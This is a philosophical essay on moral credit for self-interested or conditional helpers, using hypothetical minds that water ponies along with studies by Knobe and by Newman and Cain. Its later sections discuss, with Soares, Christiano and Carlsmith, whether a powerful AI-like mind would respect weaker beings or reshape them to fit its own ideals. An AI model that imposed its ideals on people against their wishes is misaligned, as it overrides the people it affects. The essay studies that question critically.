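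Arpaly agrees with Kant that the shopkeeper is honest only by accident, but she denies that this is because the profit motive is unreliable. Even if an invisible hand made the pursuit of profit always lead to right actions, the shopkeeper's honesty would still be accidental. Similarly, someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal happens to be reading a very good novel, but its literary merits have nothing to do with the choice. So if D's chance of stopping fell from 20 percent a year to zero, the ponies would be far better off, but D would deserve no more praise.

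Unlike Herman, she thinks an interest in doing right is neither enough nor necessary for moral worth. To show that it isn't enough, she imagines an extremist named Ron, who believes that killing is wrong only when the victim is a fellow Jew. Ron would like to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but he refrains because he wants to do the right thing. He does the right thing, but his reason has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong, so he earns no praise.

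Arpaly uses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn to show that a person can earn credit without an interest in doing right. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is theft and therefore wrong. Arpaly prefers a reading in which Huck can't turn Jim in because their time together has led him to see Jim as a person like himself, although he never draws that conclusion, over one in which he is just squeamish. On her reading, he acts for the right reason without knowing that it is one. A herdsman might likewise believe that ponies don't matter and that giving them water is wasteful, yet be unable to shut the sluice while he can see that they are thirsty. Arpaly would give him credit, though a strict follower of Kant would not.

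She explains Kant's grieving man without supposing that his motives have changed. He cares so much about other people that his concern survives his grief, whereas a fair-weather helper's concern would not. At the other extreme, a woman gives to charity on a Sunday morning because the telephone happens to ring and her credit card is near the bed. She gives for a good reason, but her concern is so shallow that she deserves little praise. Mind C is similar. It opens the sluice because the ponies are thirsty, so it earns more credit than D, but its concern would give way to almost any other use for the water.

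Mind B may deserve more credit than its record suggests. Arpaly thinks that frequent or predictable good conduct adds nothing to the credit for a single action, though it can be evidence of how much someone cares. A teacher who hasn't missed a class in 26 years is probably devoted to his students, but a colleague who became devoted only a few months ago may care just as deeply. If B would have fetched buckets in its one good July, it could earn full credit for that July even if nobody should call it kind.

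Arpaly also thinks that someone who does wrong out of indifference deserves more blame the less concern it would have taken to do right. Suppose D has more water than it can use and a machine that clears the brush. Opening the sluice would take hardly any concern for the ponies, so leaving it shut would show almost complete indifference. D could water the herd for forty summers without earning any praise and still deserve a great deal of blame for leaving the sluice shut in the forty-first.

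### Good traits without good motives

In *Uneasy Virtue* (2001), Julia Driver argues that a character trait is a moral virtue if it systematically produces good consequences. On this view, a helper can have a virtue without having good motives or knowing what is good about the way she behaves. Driver even thinks that modesty requires some ignorance, because a modest person underestimates herself.

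D might therefore have a virtue, depending on how we describe the trait. "Watering the ponies" only helps the ponies. "Looking after whatever protects its buildings" helps them while they are useful, but would lead D to drain their stream if D came to prefer a moat. If D's precautions help other creatures in most of the situations it is likely to meet, its trait may be a virtue on Driver's test, though one closer to prudence than to kindness.

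The test can seem too generous, because a mind that enjoyed flooding its neighbours' fields would have a virtue if it lived in a valley so dry that the floods always helped. A defender of Driver can accept this and point out that a trait may be worth encouraging even when its owner deserves no thanks. Driver and Arpaly can then both be right about D, because Driver judges a trait by its effects and Arpaly judges what an action shows about the agent.

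The usefulness of praising a helper is not a measure of how much credit the helper has earned. Strawson discusses philosophers who justify approval and condemnation by their usefulness in regulating behaviour, though he thinks this leaves out something vital. If only usefulness mattered, the villagers should praise a vain mind that watered the herd for the sake of its reputation, because praise would encourage it to continue. They shouldn't bother to praise D, which wants only to avoid fires, even though the vain mind's motive is no better than D's.

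### The chairman who didn't care

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, tested how ordinary people judge an agent who knows about a side effect and is indifferent to it. He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a short story. In one, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. In the other version, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman says he doesn't care at all about helping it.

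Of the people who read about the harm, 82 percent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23 percent of those who read about the help said he had helped it intentionally. A second experiment, with 42 people, replaced the chairman with a lieutenant who wants to capture a hill and doesn't care what happens to his soldiers. When his order moved them into enemy fire, 77 percent said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of danger, 30 percent said he had done so intentionally.

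Participants also rated how much blame or praise the chairman or lieutenant deserved, from 0 to 6. Across the two experiments, the average was 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise. People who gave higher ratings were more likely to call the side effect intentional. Later researchers have found the same difference between harm and help with other stories, in other cultures and among children, so it isn't specific to the original stories or to New Yorkers.

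Suppose D finds out about the village and carries on as before. The villagers still get their water, and the ponies still trample their gardens. If people judge D as they judged the chairman, they will blame it heavily for the gardens and give it almost no credit for the water, although it is equally indifferent to both.

This seems reasonable, at least for praise and blame. We expect people to care about the harm they do, and the chairman doesn't. He is just as indifferent when the programme happens to help, so he earns no praise for it. Arpaly's account gives the same result, since the chairman ignores a good reason to stop in one story and doesn't act on the good reason to go ahead in the other.

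The difference in what people call intentional is harder to justify, because the chairman has the same knowledge and the same aim in both stories. Knobe suggests that the difference in praise and blame may explain it. Our ordinary idea of acting intentionally may be partly moral, or the wish to blame someone may distort how we apply it. Knobe warns that ordinary usage doesn't settle which side effects really are intentional.

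### When doing some good looks worse than doing none

The people in Knobe's studies gave the indifferent helper a little praise. Newman and Cain (2014), in *Tainted Altruism*, found that a self-interested helper can sometimes come out below someone who is just as self-interested and helps no charity at all. In their first experiment, a man who wants to win a woman's affection spends several hours a week volunteering where she works, and does a good job. Some participants read that she worked at a homeless shelter, and others that she worked at a coffee shop. The second experiment concerned a promoter who keeps a share of the money he raises, and the third a shop owner who spends millions to attract customers. These are the average moral ratings, out of 9:

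| What the person did for his own gain | With a benefit to charity | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteered to win a woman's affection | 4.75 (homeless shelter) | 5.62 (coffee shop) |
| Raised money for a share of the proceeds | 5.53 (for a charity) | 6.24 (for a corporation) |
| Spent millions to attract customers | 5.70 (on donations) | 6.34 (on advertising) |
| The same, after a reminder of the alternative | 6.53 (on donations) | 5.49 (on advertising) |

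Participants in the promoter study also chose whom to hire. In one choice, the promoter would raise $1,100,000 for their charity and keep $55,000, while a rival would raise $1,000,000 and charge $10,000. Across a series of such choices, people who imagined running a charity passed up about $173,000 on average before they would hire the promoter, compared with about $59,000 for people who faced the same figures on behalf of a corporation.

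The last row of the table shows how easily the effect reverses. Some participants were reminded that the donor could have spent the money on advertising instead, leaving nothing for charity. Others were reminded that the advertiser could have donated his money. The donor's rating rose and the advertiser's fell, so the donor was now rated higher. Newman and Cain conclude that people compare a self-interested donor with someone who gives selflessly, but don't spontaneously compare an advertiser with anyone more generous. Newman told the Yale Daily News that people wonder why someone who does good at a profit can't be "all-the-way good".

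The effect is not very large. In each of the first three experiments the difference was less than one point out of nine, and in the third it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. A fourth experiment asked 206 people about the clothing company Gap, which had pledged half the profits from certain products to fight disease. Participants who read only about the donation rated the company's morality at 7.12. Those who also read that Gap kept the other half rated it at 5.93, about the same as the 5.86 from people who had read nothing about the campaign. Learning about the profit therefore cancelled the credit Gap got for donating, but didn't make the company seem less moral than if it had done no good. Reminding participants that Gap didn't have to donate anything brought the rating back up to 6.91.

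### Whether these judgements reveal a principle or a bias

Kant, Strawson and Arpaly all give reasons to think that a self-interested helper deserves less credit than a selfless one, but none of those reasons supports ranking him below an equally selfish person who helps nobody. The volunteer has the same motive at the shelter as at the coffee shop, so he earns the same credit in both places if credit depends on motive. If it depends on the good he does, he earns more at the shelter.

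The harsher judgement has some justification. At the shelter, the man sees people in need every week and still comes only for the woman, whereas at the coffee shop we can't see how he responds to need. Newman and Cain suggest that people may especially value genuine altruism because it helps them predict who will be generous in future. Being suspicious of mixed motives could therefore be a useful rule of thumb.

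But if the shelter revealed something bad about him, people who read both stories should have noticed it. They rated the two volunteers as about equally moral (5.11 and 5.33) and thought the work at the shelter did more good. The reminder in the later experiments is even harder to explain on this view. Everyone knows that a business can advertise instead of giving to charity, so people learned nothing new about the shop owner's motives from the reminder, yet it reversed their ranking. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Charitable Acts Are ‘Tainted’ by Personal Gain* describes the original judgement as flawed logic. Although the reminder may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted, and people who see two cases together may try to be consistent, a judgement that changes so easily is poor evidence of a moral principle.

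The difference between praise and blame in Knobe's experiments is better justified, because people can still accept the reason for it after comparing the two stories. They can remember everything about the chairman and still think he deserves blame in the story where he causes harm but no praise in the one where he helps, though he cares about neither outcome.

Another mind might protect its buildings with a strip of gravel and leave the ponies thirsty. Someone who heard only about D might dislike how it uses the herd, and judge it more harshly than someone else would judge the mind that uses gravel. Comparing them shows that both have the same motive and deserve the same credit for it, but only D gives the ponies water.

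The ponies lose nothing if we deny D credit, but they might if we refuse to deal with D. Newman and Cain describe Daniel Pallotta, whose for-profit company raised more than $305 million for charities over nine years. He earned nearly $400,000 a year from it. When this became public, critics attacked him and the company soon collapsed. By Pallotta's own account, donations from one annual fund-raiser then fell from $71 million to $11 million.

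## Deciding whether an entangled value counts like a standalone one

Mind E waters the ponies as part of a plan for a better herd, so its concern for them is an entangled value. Soares thought human concern for other creatures was entangled too, so if entanglement disqualifies E's care, it may also disqualify much of ours.

### Five dollars for the fish

Soares gave his main example while denying that humans are even micro-pseudokind. He wrote that he might satisfy the preferences of every fish if it cost him $5. But if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that eventually led the fish to "ascend" and learn the meaning of friendship, he would choose that instead, because that outcome is connected to the rest of his values.

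Soares then imagined humans meeting fledgling aliens. The humans could fulfil the aliens' desires, leave them alone to mature, or influence their development by teaching them friendship. He guessed that we would teach them friendship, and doubted that we would simply fulfil their desires. He expected someone to object that, if it took few enough resources, people might copy the whole civilisation, fulfil one copy's desires and teach the other friendship. He doubted that people would do this either. He thought people who want to do right by weaker creatures also want to influence how those creatures develop, so humans may be kind without being pseudokind.

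Soares also explained how a mind could give a goal none of its resources, even when a millionth or a trillionth of them seems too little to withhold. If the goal is close to something the mind likes better, the mind might as well spend the resources on that instead.

Christiano took Soares to mean that the fish, if they could see the future we had planned for them, would object to it as strongly as we object to murder. He replied that ordinary people stop helping in ways that the recipients hate. He also imagined a conversation among the weaker creatures before the humans arrived. One says that the humans gain nothing by murdering them and seem to care a tiny bit about being nice, so the humans may leave them a trillionth of the universe. Another says that the humans will have strong opinions about how the creatures should live, and will impose a change about as bad as murder. Christiano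 thought the first speaker understood people better.

Another participant would decide by the golden rule. If someone would be glad, on the whole, if aliens taught them to appreciate an unfamiliar value, they have a reason to teach the aliens friendship.

People have faced similar choices with one another, and there is some support in history for each side. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, the governments of the United States and Canada sent indigenous children to boarding schools to make them more like the settlers, often against their families' wishes. Since 1987, Brazil's policy has been not to initiate contact with isolated peoples in the Amazon, which is close to leaving the aliens alone.

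### Outbid care and conditional care

Entanglement can change how much a value matters to a mind, or only how much it affects the mind's choices. A small calculation shows the difference. Let P be how fully the fish get what they want, and I be how well the outcome serves the mind's other ideals. Satisfying the fish gives P = 1 and I = 0. Transforming them into creatures capable of friendship gives P = 0.4 and I = 1. Either plan carries a penalty of 0.3 for the mind. Doing nothing gives P = 0 and I = 0, with no penalty.

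Now consider three minds. A plain mind values P alone, an adding mind values P + I, and a multiplying mind values P × I. After we subtract the cost, the plans are worth this much to each of them:

| | Satisfy the fish | Transform the fish | What it does if it can't transform them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mind (P) | 0.7 | 0.1 | Satisfies them |
| Adding mind (P + I) | 0.7 | 1.1 | Satisfies them |
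| Multiplying mind (P × I) | −0.3 | 0.1 | Nothing |

The plain mind satisfies the fish, and the other two transform them. An observer who saw only this choice couldn't tell the adding mind from the multiplying mind. But the adding mind cares about what the fish want exactly as much as the plain mind does, and transforms them only because its ideal outweighs that care. The multiplying mind's care is conditional, because satisfying the fish is worth nothing to it unless they also learn friendship.

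Soares's wording fits the adding mind, because he said he might pay $5 to satisfy the fish if nothing better was on offer, whereas a multiplying mind would keep its money. His example doesn't require conditional care, though the word "entangled" may suggest it. He also described the alternative as another way of satisfying the fish, so he may have thought the fish would lose much less than the 0.6 they lose in the calculation.

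People seem to have both kinds of care for animals. Many would rather cows didn't suffer but eat beef anyway, so their care is outbid. Another participant in these debates remarked that people often do a lot to protect an endangered species but almost nothing to give its individual members what they want. Some of that concern is probably conditional on the animal being rare.

If human care is mostly outweighed by other values, Christiano is right that people give some weight to what weak creatures want, but Soares is right that this may not amount to pseudokindness. Pseudokindness means giving resources to those wants, and an adding mind that can always transform the creatures may never spend anything on satisfying the wants they already have. Nobody today can teach a fish friendship at any price, so when we see people helping fish and cows, they usually don't have the option of transforming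 the animals instead. A much more powerful mind would have that option. Where people have been able to reshape animals, they have often done so to suit themselves, as when they bred pugs and bulldogs with such flat faces that many of the dogs struggle to breathe.

Like the results for weight and share, the suggestion about copying the aliens depends on how quickly more of the same thing loses its worth, which the forum exchange left open. Suppose an adding mind has two copies of the civilisation and the resources to help both. If transforming the second copy serves the mind's ideals as much as transforming the first, it will transform both. If the second transformation adds only 0.5 to I, transforming that copy is worth 0.9 before costs and satisfying it is worth 1, so the mind will satisfy the second copy's wishes.

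When other values outweigh the adding mind's care for the fish, there is also no limit to how badly off it may leave them. Suppose a grander plan would give I = 2 but leave the fish worse off, by their own standards, than if nobody had interfered (P = −0.5). After subtracting the resources it uses, the plan is worth 1.2 to the adding mind, more than the 0.7 it would get from satisfying the fish, so it goes ahead. The multiplying mind refuses because the product is negative. The fish would be safer from that plan with the multiplying mind, whose care is only conditional, though in an ordinary year it might give them nothing.

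### Parts and wholes

Satisfying the fish is part of what the multiplying mind wants, not a means to it, although its care looks instrumental because it stops when the ideal is out of reach. G. E. Moore drew this distinction in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). If we imagine a means away but keep its result, we lose nothing good. A statue is no worse if it appeared without a chisel. If we remove a part, such as the statue's head, what remains is no longer the thing we called good. D's ponies are like the chisel, since D would lose nothing if its buildings were safe without them. The multiplying mind wants there to be contented fish who are friends, and that can't exist unless the fish are contented.

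Moore claimed more broadly that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. He thought that being conscious of a beautiful object has great value, even though the object has little or no value when nobody sees it, and merely being conscious of something may also have little value. Philosophers call such wholes organic unities. Moore was writing about what is good rather than what a particular mind values, but the structure is the same. The multiplying mind places no value on contentment or friendship without the other, but it values the two together a great deal.

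He also insisted that a part has the same value inside the whole as outside it. If contentment is worth nothing alone, it is still worth nothing when the fish have learned friendship, and only the combination has value. On this view, the multiplying mind never values the fish's contentment itself, even while providing it.

Kant's view is more generous to such a mind. In *Organic Unities*, Heathwood (2013) compares Moore and Kant on the case of someone who enjoys another person's suffering. If we simply add a good pleasure to a bad pain, the sadist's enjoyment seems to make things better. Moore can say the pleasure is still good but the whole is at least as bad as the suffering alone. Kant thought happiness is good only in someone with a good will, so he can deny that this pleasure is good at all. Similarly, we could say that the multiplying mind does value the fish's contentment, on condition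 that they have learned friendship.

Heathwood also describes a way to keep simple addition. Perhaps "someone is pleased" is too incomplete a description to have value, and only being pleased about something in particular is good or bad. On the corresponding account, the multiplying mind places no value on contentment in general but values the contentment of a fish that has friends.

All three descriptions predict the same choices, so it makes no difference to the fish which one we prefer. The choice matters more to whether we call the mind's concern care for the fish. On Kant's version, the mind can value the fish's good for its own sake under a condition, much as people value the mink coat in Korsgaard's example.

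### Whether reasons simply add up

For the multiplying mind, raising P from 0 to 1 adds 1 when I is 1 but nothing when I is 0. An observer who tests only the case where I is 0 might wrongly conclude that this mind never cares what the fish want.

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to arguments that carry a result from one case to another in this way. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives an example from James Rachels. Two men each set out to drown a cousin. One does so, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. Neither seems morally worse, so Rachels concluded that the distinction between killing and letting die doesn't matter morally in euthanasia either. According to Kagan, such arguments rely on the unstated assumption that value is additive, so that a factor contributes the same amount whatever else is present.

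Holists about reasons think that factors often fail to do this. The best-known holist, Jonathan Dancy, argues that a fact can be a reason for doing something in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. For example, heat and rain may each be a reason not to go running, but the two together may be a weaker reason than either alone, because the rain makes the heat more bearable. Dancy's *Essentially Comparative Concepts* discusses a harder case from Parfit. Parfit calls inequality a bad feature, but says it doesn't make an outcome worse if it arises merely because extra people exist. These people have lives worth living, though less good than other people's, and their existence harms nobody.

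Elsewhere, Dancy distinguishes a reason from an enabler, a condition that allows something else to be a reason without being one itself. If a promise gives me a reason to act only when nobody forced me to make it, the absence of force is an enabler. Mind E's ideal could be an enabler too. The ponies' thirst might then be E's whole reason for opening the sluice, although it would be no reason if the herd could never improve. This makes E's motive sound purer, but E still wouldn't give the ponies water in that case.

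On the opposing view, reasons are separable, meaning that each contributes its own weight regardless of the others. Keeling explains the view's appeal in *A dilemma for reasons additivity* before criticising it. The view is simple, it accounts for the feeling that considerations pull us in different directions, and it justifies comparing cases that differ in only one respect. Its defenders can also redescribe apparent exceptions. They could say that the runner's basic reason for staying at home is discomfort, and that heat and rain together cause less of it.

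We can make a similar reply about Soares's fish. Perhaps he wants them to learn friendship because fish with friends would have better lives by their own standards. If so, part of what we counted as I belongs in P, and his care is less entangled than it looked. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* goes further and casts doubt on Moore's principle itself.

Brown argues that, for some kinds of thing, the dispute makes hardly any difference. When we value states of affairs, many supposed counterexamples to adding rely on counting overlapping parts twice. With parts that don't overlap, even the multiplying mind's values add up. Suppose the fish are either contented or not, and have either learned friendship or not. Each of the four possible outcomes rules out the other three, and we can treat each ruling-out as a part. Let ruling out "contented friends" be worth −2/3,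 and ruling out each of the other outcomes be worth 1/3. The outcome with contented friends rules out the other three, so it is worth 3 × 1/3, or 1. Any other outcome rules out "contented friends" and two more, so it is worth −2/3 + 2/3, or 0. These are the values that P × I gives when P and I are each either 0 or 1.

So we can't tell from a mind's choices whether it multiplies or adds up these peculiar parts, and the difference doesn't matter to the fish. How the mind ranks whole outcomes does matter to them. If friendship is impossible, a mind that adds still prefers contented fish to miserable ones, but a mind that multiplies is indifferent. Brown thinks adding is a more substantial assumption about things whose parts can exist on their own, such as a bicycle and its pedals.

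Adding can also produce behaviour that looks conditional. Keeling discusses cases in which two reasons are each too weak alone but strong enough together. Suppose the mind must give up 1.2 units of value, instead of 0.3, to carry out either plan for the fish. The adding mind gains 0.2 by transforming the fish and would lose 0.2 by satisfying them. If transforming them becomes impossible, it does nothing, as the multiplying mind did when it had to give up only 0.3. The adding mind's care for the fish is real but too weak to outweigh what it would give up, like D's fondness for the ponies once D's buildings couldn't burn.

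### Parents and friends

If every kind of entanglement disqualified care, hardly any parent's care would count. Suppose a mother has £20 to spend on her son and pays for swimming lessons although he asked for comics, because she gives her ideals of health and courage, which he doesn't share, more weight than his wish. Nobody would doubt her love because of this, since she would buy the comics if the pool closed, and when he is thirsty in the night she brings him water without wondering whether it will improve his character.

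A father who stops answering the phone when his daughter gives up medicine is a harder case. He may have been generous to her for twenty years, and people might still say that he loved an idea of her. We would judge him less harshly if he refused to pay for her next course but came at once when she was in hospital, because that would show some care for her apart from his ambitions for her. Conditional care is therefore often a matter of degree, since someone can have a little standalone care for a person and much more that depends on an ideal.

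Good parents also differ from both the adding mind and the multiplying mind. A mother who hopes that her son will become a scientist would not exchange him for a cleverer boy who would fulfil that ideal better, because she holds it for her son in particular. A mind that only adds up contentment and ideals would accept the exchange if it raised the total.

Friendship is often a better comparison than parenthood for the relationship between a powerful mind and a mature civilisation. Two women who met through a chess club may want each other to play well, and one may spend an evening going through the other's mistakes instead of having the drink her friend had hoped for. If a stroke leaves one of them unable to play, the other will still visit if she is a friend. But a friend has much less right than a parent to decide what someone should become. A small child has few settled ideals of her own,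 so somebody has to shape her. A friend who secretly rearranged another adult's life to make her braver would be overstepping, however fond of her he was. So care can include an ideal and still be real, but real care doesn't by itself entitle the carer to impose that ideal.

### Creatures with different ideals

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Being nicer than Clippy* is about how to treat agents whose values differ from ours. Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only to turn everything into paperclips. Carlsmith points out that a mind wanting only to fill the universe with pleasure could be just as deadly, because human bodies are an inefficient way to turn matter into pleasure. So a mind can have better ideals than Clippy's and still not be nice.

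On his account, a nice mind also gives some intrinsic weight to other agents' preferences. The fact that aliens don't want to die is itself a reason not to kill them, though other reasons could in principle outweigh it. He rejects the extreme version, in which a mind only satisfies everyone's preferences, partly because sadists have preferences too. The adding mind meets his condition, but the multiplying mind fails it because it gives no weight to what the fish want once friendship is impossible.

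But Carlsmith thinks niceness also involves respecting boundaries. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people whose main wish is to make paperclips, and who fill their gardens and garages with them. Other people have no business interfering, even if they think this a waste, just as they should not stop a neighbour from collecting stamps. He calls wishes about what others do within their own sphere "meddling preferences". He also considers a man who wakes up with the power to take over a civilisation of peaceful paperclip-makers, who do not suffer but are not very happy either. Carlsmith finds it very plausible that the man should mostly leave them alone, perhaps by escaping to another planet, even though the man likes fun far more than paperclips.

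The fledgling aliens are in much the same position as those paperclip-makers, and wanting to teach them friendship whether they like it or not is a meddling preference. The arithmetic doesn't distinguish between two ways Soares could spend his $5. If he buys a concert ticket, he has put his ideals ahead of the fish, but they are no worse off than before. If he spends the money on remaking them, they have to live with the result. Respect for boundaries permits the concert ticket, but it would permit transforming the aliens only if they agreed.

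Suppose that the adding mind respects boundaries and lets the aliens choose between its two plans. If they care only about P, they will choose the plan that satisfies their present desires, which gives them 1 instead of 0.4. The mind then gets a net 0.7 instead of 1.1, so it loses 0.4 by respecting their choice. A mind willing to accept that loss still has entangled ideals, but it is much safer to live beside than an adding mind with no such limit.

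Fish can't be consulted like this, and Carlsmith admits the details are difficult. He asks, for example, whether wild animals have rights to their territory. He accepts that preventing serious suffering can justify crossing a boundary, as when someone intervenes to stop a parent abusing a child at home. He also doesn't think respect for boundaries is enough for a good future. He thinks it would be a catastrophic waste if the paperclip sect fairly gained control of most of the universe's resources and turned nearly all of them into paperclips, even if everyone else kept a safe and ample share. Someone also has to care about joy, love and beauty, so a mind with no ideals of its own would not be an improvement on E.

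Soares was predicting what humans would do with fledgling aliens, while Carlsmith is mostly arguing about what they should do. Carlsmith does claim that people often have this ethic already, or at least that liberals think they do. But people can sincerely think they are tolerant and still find reasons to intervene when they have the power. So his account is much better evidence that our idea of niceness includes respect for others' aims than that humans would leave the aliens alone.

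### Taking away the rival plan

To test Mind E, suppose it is choosing between opening the sluice for the ponies as they are and using the same water for a training programme that will make them wiser and gentler. The programme leaves them with less of what they want now, so the two plans have the same values as satisfying and transforming the fish, respectively.

The test first removes the rival plan by making E believe that training is permanently impossible. Otherwise, E might water the herd to keep it alive for a later attempt. The test then varies how much E must give up to open the sluice. Finally, it brings the training programme back and varies how much E's ideal matters to E. The table shows the results for three versions of E, including a mostly conditional one that values 0.2P + P × I.

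| | Outbid (P + I) | Conditional (P × I) | Mostly conditional (0.2P + P × I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both plans possible, each costing 0.3 | Trains the ponies | Trains the ponies | Trains the ponies |
| Training impossible, sluice costs 0.3 | Opens the sluice | Keeps it shut | Keeps it shut |
| Training impossible, sluice costs 0.1 | Opens the sluice | Keeps it shut | Opens the sluice |
| Both plans possible at 0.3, ideal matters half as much | Opens the sluice | Does neither | Does neither |

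The last row is especially informative. When E becomes less attached to its ideal, the ponies get more of what they want if E's care was outbid, but they lose the help they had if its care was conditional.

If E still opens the sluice when training is impossible and doing so takes an ordinary sacrifice, its concern for the ponies counts like a standalone value when we ask whether it cares about them. We should then judge its kindness as we would anyone else's, by the range of circumstances in which it helps and how much it will give up. But we still can't predict that the ponies will get what they want, because E may have a plan for them that it likes better. We also need to know whether E would let them refuse that plan.

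If E opens the sluice only when it has to give up very little to do so, it has some standalone care, but most of its help depends on the ideal. In a valley where the herd could never improve, E might be little better for the ponies than Mind C. If E won't give up anything at all to open the sluice, it values their drinking only as part of the better herd. It isn't using them as D does, and it may work hard for them while the ideal is within reach. But if a disease left the ponies unable to learn, E would stop helping just when they needed it most, and few people would call that kindness towards the ponies themselves.

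Another variation tests whether E is attached to these particular ponies. Someone offers E a herd of goats that learn twice as fast, but E has water for only one herd. If E abandons the ponies for the goats, it cared about whichever animals could best fulfil its ideal, and the ponies were replaceable to it in a way that a child is not to a good parent.

An observer who can't change E's beliefs or offer it goats may still be able to run a rough version of the test. Most herds include an old mare who will have no more foals and is too set in her ways to learn. If she is stranded across the valley and E sends her water, although the rest of the herd will never know, E probably wants her to have it whether or not the herd improves.
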